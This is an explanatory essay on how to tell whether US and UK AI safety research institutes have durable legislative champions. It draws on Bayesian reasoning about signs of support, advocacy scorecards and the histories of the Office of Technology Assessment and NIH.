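# How to tell whether AI safety research has durable champions in legislatures

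## Why a public research programme needs legislative champions

AI safety research examines how AI systems can cause harm, either through their own faults or through deliberate misuse, and how to detect and prevent it. Much of it consists of evaluation, in which researchers test whether a model can, for instance, help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Companies and universities do most of this work, but since 2023 governments have paid for some of it too. The best-known public bodies are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute.

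A government that starts a public research programme does not commit the next government to it. Funding comes up for renewal every year or every few years, often before people who took no part in founding the programme, and the event that prompted it may no longer be in the news. The programme therefore needs someone in the legislature who wants it to continue. A legislative champion is a legislator who repeatedly uses time, bargaining power or political capital (favours and goodwill among colleagues) to support a programme, and who has some influence over its law or funding.

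Many people who look like champions are not. A member who signs on to one bill because a colleague asked, and never returns to the subject, is a one-time sponsor. A member who praises the programme at a hearing is a sympathetic speaker, and praise commits the member to nothing. Even a tireless advocate is not a champion without influence, which in practice usually means a seat on the right committee or the ability to persuade someone who has one.

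A US cabinet secretary or a UK secretary of state has far more direct power over a research body than any legislator, but serves the government of the day and cannot bind a successor. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House panel that writing CAISI into law was an important part of the administration's AI agenda, MeriTalk reported. His support is useful, but it will last only as long as he keeps his job and the president stays interested.

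Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, comes closer to the definition. He co-led the House's bipartisan AI task force in the previous Congress, sponsors the bill that would give CAISI a legal basis, and argued at the same hearing that it is unhealthy for each new administration to start its own agency. But his influence is about to shrink, because the Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, in the November 2026 midterms, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

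Support for a research programme is durable if it has outlasted at least one adverse event: a change of party control, an attempted cut, a change of mission, or the departure of the first sponsor. Durable support usually also needs a constituency, meaning the legislators, and the organised groups and voters behind them, who would object to cuts. If a champion has no constituency, a single lost election can leave the programme without a defender.

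### Two institutes that governments founded on their own authority

Neither institute was created by legislation. The American one was founded in November 2023 under President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" Reshapes US AI Governance, Sparks Controversy*. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute* says that the institute was announced at the UK's AI Safety Summit, that Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, and that the first $10 million followed in March. Some accounts put the founding in late 2024, which cannot be right if the institute had a director and a budget by March 2024.

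Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office, in January 2025, but the institute survived. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI, complaining that "censorship and regulations" had too long been justified in the name of national security. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the centre and its testing within NIST. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess rival countries' systems and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

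In autumn 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", the centre changed its name for a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its functions in nearly the same words as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Bills in Congress still use the abbreviation CAISI.

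In Britain, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in November 2023, around the time of the same summit. Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both institutes lost the word "Safety" from their names within four months of each other, each under a different party from the one that founded it.

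### Why safety research is exposed

If evaluation works, it prevents an accident or an attack, and nobody can identify the people who were spared. The benefit is spread thinly across the whole population and people in other countries, some of whom will never hear of the institute. With a shipyard or a military base, by contrast, several thousand voters in one district know whose jobs depend on the next vote, and so does their representative.

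CAISI's small budget makes this worse. It gets $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). The money pays for a small specialist staff, so almost no House district has a stake in it. Even split evenly among all 435 districts, it would come to only about $23,000 each. A small budget has the advantage that cutting it saves almost nothing, but it also means that a legislator who lets it lapse in exchange for something bigger will hear few complaints.

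Public worry about AI is not enough to protect a research programme without legislative champions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and notes that voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Those voters have had an influence on electricity bills and land use, but nothing in the poll suggests that many of them would notice if a testing office in the Commerce Department closed.

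The last source of exposure is legal. An executive can rename, redirect or empty out whatever it created by its own decision, as the past year at CAISI shows. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that its staff now report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters dispatch of 12 October, relayed a report in The Information that three senior officials were to move there and answer to Kratsios and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and some people quoted by the AP think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and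 money. Whether these changes help or harm the centre, the administration does not need to ask Congress to make them.

A statute would not have prevented all of that, because a president can leave a post vacant whether or not the body has a statute. But a statute can fix the body's existence, its place in government, its functions and its duty to report, so that changing them requires a new law. The renaming order is limited in this way. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, it covers websites, reports and other "non-statutory documents", but leaves the definition of artificial intelligence in the US Code alone. To change that, the president's science adviser has to draft language for legislation. The centre's own name, by contrast, had changed by 12 October.

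A research programme can survive a change of administration without a statute, as CAISI did when Trump succeeded Biden. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, credited bipartisan support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants a stronger centre and so has an interest in believing this. It is at least as likely that the new administration found a use for people who could test Chinese models, in which case the centre is safe only while it remains useful for that.

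### How a US programme gets its law and its money

Congress handles the legal basis and the money separately, in different committees, and a programme can have either one without the other.

The legal basis starts with a bill, which a member of either chamber introduces. The chamber refers it to the committee of jurisdiction, the one responsible for that subject. Bills about NIST go to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee in the House and the Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee in the Senate. Most bills die at this stage because the chair never schedules them. If the chair does, the committee holds a markup, a meeting at which members propose amendments and vote on whether to send the bill on. The chair has considerable control over the markup. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Representative Luz Rivas, a California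 Democrat, said at a House Science markup in June 2026 that the majority had threatened to withdraw a whole bill on data centres if she offered her amendment, and she did not offer it.

The bill then needs a vote of the full chamber. In the House, the majority's leaders decide which bills get one. In the Senate, most bills need either 60 votes to end debate or the consent of every senator, so a single objection can block a small bill that nobody has time to fight for. Sponsors therefore try to attach such bills to legislation that has to pass, typically the annual defence policy bill. Both chambers must then approve the same text, and the president must sign it, before the two-year Congress ends and every unfinished bill expires. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that in late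 November 2026 Obernolte and his colleagues still hoped to pass their AI bill, which would establish CAISI in law, before that date.

A law of this kind is an authorization. It creates a programme or body and may cap its funding, but the money comes from a separate appropriation. Each year the House and Senate Appropriations Committees write spending bills for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October, and the Commerce, Justice and Science bill funds NIST. A committee report or explanatory statement accompanies each bill. Its instructions and funding directions, called report language, can single out a unit too small to have its own line in the bill. When Congress misses the October deadline, as it usually does, a stopgap law generally holds agencies' funding near the previous year's level.

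CAISI illustrates the gap between authorization and appropriation. The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would authorize $20 million a year for the centre, twice the "up to $10 million" that Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026, but passing it would not by itself provide any money. The centre already spends appropriated money under NIST's general powers although, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out, Congress has never formally authorized it. By convention authorization comes before appropriation, but Congress often ignores that order. A programme therefore needs supporters in both processes if it is to last, and they are seldom the same people.

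The British budget process is shorter and gives individual legislators a smaller role. The Treasury sets departmental budgets in multi-year spending reviews, only ministers may propose spending, and the House of Commons almost always approves the resulting estimates unchanged. An MP therefore cannot add funding for UK AISI to a spending bill and has to press ministers through questions, debates and committee inquiries.

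### Three things a legislator may support

"Support for AI safety" can mean three things, and legislators have reason to leave it vague. It can mean safety research and evaluation, using public staff and money to find out what AI systems can do and how they fail. It can mean regulation that requires developers to test, report, wait or stop. It can also mean promoting AI development itself through research computing, data, prizes and training, usually for the sake of national leadership in AI.

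AI testing, regulation and development spending face different opposition. A voluntary testing centre costs taxpayers a little and obliges no company to do anything. Regulation imposes costs on a few rich firms that can fight back. Development spending has willing recipients in industry and the universities, and hardly anyone campaigns against it. A legislator can therefore easily support one of these policies and avoid the fights over the others.

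A legislator could vote for the American AI Security Act without caring whether CAISI exists. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day government review of powerful models before release, which the government could extend by another 30 days. Voting for this would show strong support for regulation and, in a sense, for evaluation, but the bill directs the Commerce Department to write the rules and the National Security Agency to examine the models.

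Legislators can use research as a substitute for regulation. A member who wants to respond to public alarm without binding anyone can fund voluntary tests, while a member who thinks voluntary tests are too weak may see little point in funding them. So support for research and support for regulation need not rise together, and in some legislators one may displace the other.

CAISI's mission also blurs the categories, because it includes testing for dangerous capabilities, resisting foreign regulation and tracking the competition with China. A June letter about the centre, on the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) page, cites CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Legislators may sincerely support CAISI for such work without also supporting research on, say, whether American models deceive their testers.

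Support for the centre is also harder to judge when a bill combines it with other measures. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell have introduced twice, would authorize the centre alongside prize competitions, public datasets and new testbeds (facilities for trying out technology), and its sponsors present it as a bill for American leadership. The draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, combines a statute for CAISI with shared research computing, a duty on large developers to report critical safety incidents, and preemption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one. A legislator could vote for or against a package like that because of any of its parts. The House Science Committee backed the bill on CAISI alone unanimously, whereas Trahan and Obernolte have run into trouble over another joint bill,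 the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is rewriting that bill so that it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, and may go ahead without him. Their disagreement is over regulation, so we can't infer from it how either of them would vote on the centre's budget.

Individual legislators' records are mixed. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was among those who resisted attaching the Young–Cantwell bill to the defence bill in 2024, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. By September 2026 he was negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, according to Semafor's sources, cited in Alex LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Cruz may have changed his mind after a summer of security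 incidents, or he may have objected to that institute and not to safety law; his record so far doesn't show which. Cantwell has supported all three causes. She put her name to the innovation bill, which included the centre's authorization, and in October 2026 to a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks, reported in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The three kinds of support sometimes go together, but a speech or a vote for one is weak evidence of support for the others, and the only good evidence that a legislator supports safety research is something they have done for that research.

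## What makes a sign of support informative

A member of Congress may join an AI caucus, sign a letter, sponsor a bill, or hold up a spending bill until a research programme gets its money back. Some of these acts are good evidence that the member will still back the programme in a bad year, and others are hardly evidence at all. An act is evidence of durable support only if committed legislators are more likely to do it than uncommitted ones. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability that a committed legislator would do the act, divided by the probability that an uncommitted one would.

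Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

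Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20% of a legislature's members would keep defending a safety research programme through a change of government or an attempted cut. Suppose also that 90% of those members join the AI caucus, and so do 60% of the other members, because joining requires nothing of them and looks good. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Learning that a member has joined raises the odds that they are such a defender from 0.25 to 0.375, and the probability from 20% to about 27%.

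Now suppose we know only that a member once defended the programme to her own disadvantage, perhaps by opposing her party's leaders over a cut. Half of the committed members and 5% of the others would do this, so the ratio is 10. The odds rise to 2.5 and the probability to about 71%.

A head count gives the same answers. In a chamber of 100, with 20 committed members and 80 others, 66 members join the caucus, but only 18 of them are committed. Only 14 make the costly defence, but 10 of them are committed. The defence is much better evidence of commitment than caucus membership, even though fewer committed members make it, because uncommitted members so rarely do. The result is also sensitive to how rarely they do. If 10% of uncommitted members made the defence instead of 5%, the probability that a defender is committed would fall from 71% to 56%.

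The absence of a sign is also evidence. In this example, a member who stays out of the caucus has only a 6% chance of being committed, while one who has never made a politically risky defence still has a 12% chance. Easy acts such as joining a caucus are therefore more useful for ruling members out than for finding champions.

### Several signs from one event

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several signs of support can overstate the evidence when the signs come from the same event. Suppose a sponsor launches a bill at a press conference, and by evening the same names appear on the list of cosponsors and on a letter to the appropriators. If sponsoring or cosponsoring the bill, appearing at its launch and signing the letter each have a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying them gives a ratio of 8 and raises the probability that a member is a durable champion from 20% to 67%.

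But if the sponsor's staff asked for all three on the same afternoon, then anyone who agreed to the first probably agreed to the others, committed or not. The second and third acts would then add no information, so the combined ratio would still be 2 and the right answer would be 33%. In general, the ratio for each further act should be calculated only among legislators who have already performed the earlier ones. For the letter, this means comparing the share of committed cosponsors who sign it with the share of uncommitted cosponsors who do. If nearly all of both groups sign, the ratio is close to 1.

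In practice, this means grouping acts by the occasion that prompted them before counting them. Alex LaCasse linked Congress's attention to AI in autumn 2026 to that year's autonomous cyberattacks. If a member who had done nothing on the subject before held a hearing, signed a letter and cosponsored a bill in those months, those acts are closer to one sign of support than to three. The same problem arises across members. When one energetic colleague recruits ten cosponsors, their names are partly evidence about the recruiter.

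### Four tests for a sign

Nobody has good data on how often committed and uncommitted legislators do most of these things. Coe, Shaleva and colleagues (2021) reviewed more than 170 documents on cultivating political champions for the Gates Foundation in *Champions for 'Life'*, and knew of no review that had followed such efforts over the very long term. The likelihood ratios therefore have to be judged, and four questions make that judgement less arbitrary: how much the legislator risks or gives up by showing support, how specific the support is to safety research, how long it lasts, and how much power the legislator has over the programme's law or money.

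A sign of support is more informative when the legislator gives up something they could have used elsewhere, such as floor time, a chair's goodwill or a place in a bill that has to pass. The size of the programme doesn't matter. The sponsor of a bill to authorize $20 million a year gives up almost nothing, because the money isn't the sponsor's and the appropriators can ignore the figure. When the majority at the House Science markup threatened to withdraw a whole bill over Luz Rivas's amendment, she gave way, as most members would have. If she had insisted, we would know much more about how strongly she felt. But giving something up can also bring a reward unrelated to the programme. A Maryland member who fights for NIST may be protecting jobs at its campus in Gaithersburg. That support could well be durable, but it is for NIST, and would do little for CAISI if the agency gave up the centre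 to save something larger.

This is why the act also has to be specific to safety research. Catholic Relief Services' *The Congressional Champion Scale* (2020), a guide for people who lobby their own representatives, warns that a member of Congress may rank differently on the scale for different issues. So a legislator needs separate ratings for safety research, regulation and AI development. Often an act is either specific or politically risky, but not both. The House Science Committee's unanimous vote for a bill on CAISI alone was about as specific as a vote can be, but with no opposition, it carried almost no political risk.

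Persistence is the trait that the literature on champions mentions most often, according to Coe and colleagues. Repeated support is better evidence of it when more has changed between one act and the next. Three speeches over three years, with an election and a change of party control in between, are harder to explain without some lasting commitment than three speeches in a week after a cyberattack, which may all have the same cause. Coe and colleagues estimate that advocates who invest in champions must wait at least four years for robust evidence that this has worked, and both AI institutes are barely three years old.

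Power determines how much a legislator's commitment can help the programme, but unlike the other three, it is not evidence of that commitment. In *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*, Coffman and Reed list six criteria for a legislator's influence: belonging to the majority party, expertise in the subject, seniority, reputation among colleagues, a seat on a key committee, and a formal leadership post. They rate a legislator who meets at most one of these as "not very influential" and give the chair of a key committee the top rating. Every House Republican, including Jay Obernolte, will fail the majority-party criterion on 3 January 2027, even if their views haven't changed. Influence ratings therefore need to be redone after each election.

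### A coding rule for texts

Much of the record consists of bills, letters, speeches and committee reports, and vague language can make them look more alike than they are. A simple rule is to ask the same four yes-or-no questions about each text.

| Question | Counts as yes | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name a research or evaluation function? | Testing models for dangerous capabilities; studying how models fail | "Promoting trustworthy AI" |
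| Does it name a responsible body? | CAISI, NIST, UK AISI | "The government", "relevant agencies" |
| Does it give an amount? | $20 million a year | "Adequate resources" |
| Does it give a duration? | Named fiscal years; a permanent body | The deadline for a single report |

A coder should record the wording behind each answer, because a bare yes can mislead. The fiscal 2026 appropriation for CAISI specifies an amount, but that amount is "up to $10 million", so NIST could spend less and still comply. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill specifies an evaluation function and the bodies responsible for it, but those bodies are the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency. The bill's 30 days are the length of one model's review, not the programme's duration.

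The rule mainly measures specificity. A bill with four yeses may have required no more from its sponsor than a bill with one, especially if an outside group drafted it. But a text with no yeses provides almost no evidence of support for safety research, even if its author speaks warmly of safety.

Most political statements would probably do badly. *Evaluating Advocacy for Policy Implementation* (2017) describes a similar exercise by the aid organisation CARE. Working with the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, CARE collected statements that about a dozen US officials had made about child marriage from 2013 to 2016, and compared each with a list of 33 points on causes, effects and remedies. It rated a statement's focus "weak" if the statement mentioned child marriage briefly and had at most one sentence on any of the points, "moderate" if it had two or more such sentences, and "strong"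 if child marriage was the main subject of at least one paragraph. Of the longer statements, such as speeches and articles, 13% had a strong focus and 22% a moderate one. The other two-thirds or so did little more than mention the subject, even though CARE had chosen most of these officials because they worked on it or could influence it. CARE cautions that better statements do not by themselves show any change in programmes or funding.

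### How advocates have scored champions

Advocacy groups have been trying to measure legislators' commitment for years, mostly to find out whether their own lobbying works. The best-known tool is the champion scorecard in Devlin-Foltz and Molinaro's *Champions and “Champion-ness”* (Aspen Institute, October 2010). An evaluator lists the things a champion might say or do, gives each one points according to its importance, and tracks which ones a legislator does. The scorecard is meant to measure degrees of commitment and how they change, whereas a voting record only separates supporters from opponents.

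Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012), in *Advocacy Evaluation*, give a sample version for members of Congress, which scores acts from 1 to 5 in three groups. Acts that show interest, such as attending an event, earn 1 or 2 points. Acts that raise awareness earn 1 to 4, with 2 for an opinion article, 3 for an interview with national media, and 4 for organising an event. Acts that advance policy earn from 2 points for signing a letter to policymakers to 5 for starting one's own initiative. The scores reflect a hypothetical client's priorities, so they can look odd to someone with different ones. For example, calling on international bodies for more funding earns 4 points, while meeting senior officials to raise awareness earns 5. According to the accompanying text, sponsoring legislation should earn the most, but the sample has no line for it.

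CARE used a scorecard of this kind for members of Congress whom it had taken to see aid projects abroad. According to Aylward in *Week 45*, CARE multiplied the points for each activity by the number of times the member did it, and charted the totals before and after the trip. Organising a hearing earned more points than asking a helpful question at one. The manager in charge told Aylward that the scoring was "subjective" but "a place to start", while Devlin-Foltz and Molinaro had said the tool could be "reasonably objective". Both descriptions are fair, because two people can usually agree on whether a member organised a hearing, but there is no obvious way to decide how many speeches a hearing is worth.

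The multiplication is a more serious weakness. CARE later adapted the scorecard for officials in the executive branch, with 29 actions worth between 1 and 8 points. One mention of the issue on Twitter or Facebook earned 3 points, so three mentions earned more than releasing the government's child marriage strategy, which earned 8. Congress had required the strategy by law, and CARE had spent years seeking it.

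Adding up points would be equivalent to Bayes' rule if the acts were independent and each act's points were proportional to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, because likelihood ratios multiply and their logarithms therefore add. In the earlier example, the defence would then deserve nearly six times as many points as caucus membership. But the acts are not independent. Someone who has tweeted about an issue nine times is very likely to tweet a tenth time, whether or not they are committed, so the tenth tweet should add almost no points.

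The pilot with officials also showed how much a total can depend on what is easy to find. One State Department official scored 344 points, 244 of them for raising awareness through speeches, articles and similar work. An official at the US Agency for International Development scored lower, but almost entirely for putting policy into practice and funding it, which CARE considered more significant. CARE suspected that part of the difference arose because anyone can search for speeches, whereas much of the work on policy and budgets never becomes public. Funding was the hardest to trace, because CARE could not reliably tell new funds from existing funds that had been moved, and the congressional staff its partners interviewed could not get enough information either.

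Coffman and Reed describe a different approach, policymaker ratings, which the Harvard Family Research Project developed because counts of bills, cosponsors and votes seemed inadequate. At least three to five advocates who know the legislators rate each one's support and influence from 1 to 4, and their own confidence in those ratings from 1 to 3. A legislator who has only expressed a favourable view gets a 2 for support, one who occasionally acts on it gets a 3, and one who regularly leads on the issue and is known as a champion gets a 4. Rating support and influence separately distinguishes commitment from power, which a single total cannot do. However, the raters want the cause to succeed and may mistake polite acquaintances for champions. Stachowiak, Afflerback and Howlett tried modified versions in three settings for *Measuring Political Will*. They treat political will as a combination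 of a legislator's opinion, its intensity, and the issue's importance to that legislator, who may sincerely favour safety research but consider many other issues more important.

Coe and colleagues found that advocates' frameworks typically rate a champion's actions without checking whether they lead to laws or budgets, and simply assume that they do. As a counterexample, they describe how advocates of foreign aid spent years cultivating senior Conservatives in Britain, yet a Conservative government abolished the Department for International Development as an independent department. A scorecard of friendly acts would presumably have shown strong support until shortly before that decision.

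### Quiet support and signs on request

A legislator's silence is weak evidence of indifference, because some of the most useful support is invisible. A senior appropriator can protect a small programme with a phone call. A Republican who values CAISI's testing may have good reason not to praise a body that began under Biden. Coe and colleagues report that some politicians who work with the European Parliamentary Forum on sexual and reproductive health are likewise more effective behind the scenes than they would be in public. In the illustrative example, half of the committed members never make a politically risky public defence, and not having made one only lowers a member's probability of being committed from 20% to 12%.

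Quiet support can still be detected, though it may take reports from other people. Coffman and Reed give credit for encouraging colleagues or playing a part in budget negotiations, and use the confidence rating to show how good the information is. The lowest rating covers third-hand reports and cases such as a legislator's staff saying they "love the issue" in a small meeting where they feel pressure to be positive. Budget changes can also be evidence of quiet support. If a committee restores money that the president's budget had removed, someone on the committee probably wanted it back, even if nobody says who. This is better evidence about the committee than about any one member, and it doesn't show whether the motive was safety research or something else, such as competition with China. Quiet support is also harder to replace, because when a secret supporter retires, the programme's other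 supporters may not know that they need to find someone new.

The opposite problem is that advocates can get visible signs of support by asking for them. Healthcare-NOW's *Legislator Scoring System* (2017), a guide for campaigners, tells them to base every rating above neutral on an act they can request, such as cosponsoring a bill, and then to request it. This is sensible campaigning, but it makes the signs less informative. Suppose that 20% of members are committed, and that 60% of committed members and 15% of the others would cosponsor a bill unprompted. The ratio of these rates is 4, and a cosponsor has a 50% chance of being committed. If advocates then visit every office and the rates rise to 80% and 50%, the ratio drops to 1.6 and the chance to 29%. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it.

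Aylward describes a congresswoman who was an active supporter right after a trip with CARE but then became less active. CARE showed her chief of staff its scorecard, which charted her decline, and she went on to cosponsor a relevant bill. Her enthusiasm may have returned, since she had been active before and nobody forced her to sign. But the sequence would also fit an office that wanted its chart to look better, and someone who saw only the cosponsorship would have missed that explanation.

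Targeting by advocates makes some signs of support less informative than others. Asking makes an act that requires no sacrifice much more common among uncommitted legislators, because the only thing stopping them was that nobody had asked. It has less effect on an act that still requires a sacrifice. A member with no real interest in CAISI will usually refuse to fight the party leadership for it, however many advocates visit. So it helps to find out who asked for an act and what the legislator gave up to perform it. It also helps to give more weight to what legislators do in response to unexpected events, before anyone has had time to organise a request.

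## What happened to earlier research programmes

Neither AI institute has existed long enough to show which early signs of support predict survival, but we know what became of older research programmes. In the 1990s Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, cancelled a particle accelerator that was one-fifth complete, and stopped NASA's search for radio signals from other civilisations. The budget of the National Institutes of Health, which two legislators had multiplied a generation earlier, kept growing. All four programmes had defenders in both parties, often senior ones, so bipartisan support can't explain why only the NIH survived.

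### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on the likely effects of new technologies. Members were tired of relying on the executive branch's experts to judge that branch's own proposals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the founding statute gave OTA a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. The office's annual funding rose from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, and it produced about 750 reports and papers.

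On paper the programme was secure, with a permanent legal basis, two decades of appropriations and a formal role for senior members of both parties. According to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), a 1991 joint project of a conservative and a centrist think tank found that members of both parties considered it highly credible. But some critics complained that its studies took so long that Congress had often decided before they arrived, and some Republicans never forgave its sceptical work on President Reagan's missile defence plan.

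The 1994 election gave Republicans control of both chambers for the first time in 40 years. The new majority had promised to shrink the government and wanted to start with Congress. The House spending bill for the legislative branch contained no money for OTA. Ron Packard, the California Republican who chaired the responsible subcommittee, conceded that the office had done good work but argued that other agencies could do it.

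Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, tried to save it. Vic Fazio, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had offered an amendment to restore the office. Houghton proposed to change Fazio's amendment so that OTA would get $15 million, about a third less than before, and become part of the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' research requests. AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), a bulletin of the American Institute of Physics, describes what happened on the House floor that June. Houghton's version won by 228 to 201, but the House then rejected the combined amendment by 213 to 214. Democrats accused the Republican leadership of ignoring two of their members who were still trying to vote. After an uproar the leaders agreed to set the result aside, and the next day the House approved the $15 million by 220 to 204. (The Congressional Research Service's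 history says that the amendment did not pass, but the same history quotes a Senate committee report which says that it did.)

On 20 July the Senate voted 54 to 45 against a rescue similar to the one the House had passed, although two senior Republicans, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, had sponsored it with four Democrats. The two chambers' bills then went to a conference committee, which writes the final text. According to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995), all but one of the Republicans likely to sit on that committee seemed to oppose the office. Among them were Packard and his Senate counterpart, Connie Mack of Florida. The conferees dropped OTA a week later, and it closed on 29 September. The day before it closed, Houghton put a tribute to its staff, *In Memoriam* (1995), into the Congressional Record.

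By the tests in the previous section, Houghton's amendment was about as good a sign of commitment as a legislator can give. It named one body and one sum, and he offered it against the wishes of his own party's leaders. But it was a poor guide to OTA's prospects, because the people who controlled the final text wanted to close the office.

Money can't have been the main reason. As Fazio pointed out, the House bill was already $26 million under its spending limit, more than OTA's entire budget. Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, concludes that Congress picked the office because it had a tiny budget, low visibility and no constituency. A majority that wanted to look frugal, but feared the interests behind larger programmes, could close OTA without offending almost anyone. OTA's careful neutrality had made it few enemies but had also left it with few people who would fight for it, and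 its support was narrow even within Congress. An interview in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* attributes this narrow support to the fact that the reports were used mainly by staff of the committees that had commissioned them, and much less often by the offices of ordinary members.

Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the 1972 statute, so supporters need only an appropriation to bring the office back. They have repeatedly failed to get one. The House voted down Rush Holt's attempt to restore some of the office's functions by 252 to 115 in 2004, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). It rejected another amendment by 217 to 195 in 2018, this time largely on party lines, as Defense One's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reported. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but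 the final law left it out.

Part of OTA's work later resumed at Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which Packard had named as one of the agencies that could take it over. About seven years later, in 2002, Congress began paying the GAO to carry out technology assessments, starting with a pilot of up to $500,000. In 2019 the GAO set up a science and technology office with 49 analysts and plans for 140.

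### The National Institutes of Health under Hill and Fogarty

Unlike OTA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had champions in Congress with direct power over its budget. From the late 1940s to the late 1960s, the two main ones were Democrats. John Fogarty of Rhode Island chaired the House subcommittee that wrote the NIH's appropriation. Lister Hill of Alabama chaired the equivalent Senate subcommittee and the committee responsible for health legislation.

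They also had outside help. The National Library of Medicine's *Mary Lasker and the Growth of the National Institutes of Health* describes how Mary Lasker, a philanthropist, ran a lobby with her friend Florence Mahoney and Mike Gorman, a journalist she had hired. Lasker gave both legislators' committees figures on the deaths and disability that diseases caused, and on the income, and therefore the taxes, that the country lost as a result. The annual budget hearings followed a script that began with Fogarty scolding administration officials for cutting back the NIH.

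In the 1950s the institutes faced the threat of small budget increases or none, rather than abolition, from President Eisenhower's budget office. Hill and Fogarty responded by appropriating more than he had asked for. Lasker described these fights in interviews that Columbia University later published (Columbia University Libraries, *Mary Lasker*). According to the interviews, five of the institutes received $59 million in one year, $14.8 million (a third) more than Eisenhower had requested. Lasker remembered that one member missed the crucial meeting to go to a wedding, and thought the cause would have been in great trouble if another, a friend of hers, had not been there. She also recalled that for the fiscal 1957 budget, Hill questioned witnesses with material that she and Gorman had written, and that Republican senators attended his hearings too. By fiscal 1959, she said, the lobby was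 publishing its own "citizens' budget", which asked for $301 million, against $221 million the year before.

Hill and Fogarty had allies in the executive branch as well as in Lasker's lobby, which she had every reason to remember as decisive. The National Library of Medicine's *Redefining the Federal Role in Public Health, Medical Research, and Education, 1949-1960* names NIH's director, James Shannon, and two of Eisenhower's health secretaries, who sometimes pressed for more than the president wanted.

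According to NIH's own history, the agency's budget grew from $8 million in 1947 to more than $1 billion in 1966, an average of about 29% a year before adjusting for inflation. Federal spending on research of all kinds rose quickly in this period, so Hill and Fogarty weren't responsible for the whole increase, but they were largely the reason Congress regularly gave the agency more than the president requested.

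Support for NIH passed two of the tests of durability by surviving the departure of its first sponsors and a change of party control. Fogarty died in 1967 and Hill retired two years later, yet by 1974 research grants alone had reached $1 billion. The Republican Congress that closed OTA in 1995 gave NIH more money, according to the headline of The Cancer Letter's *NIH Emerges From Republican Revolution With Another Increase in Appropriations* (1996).

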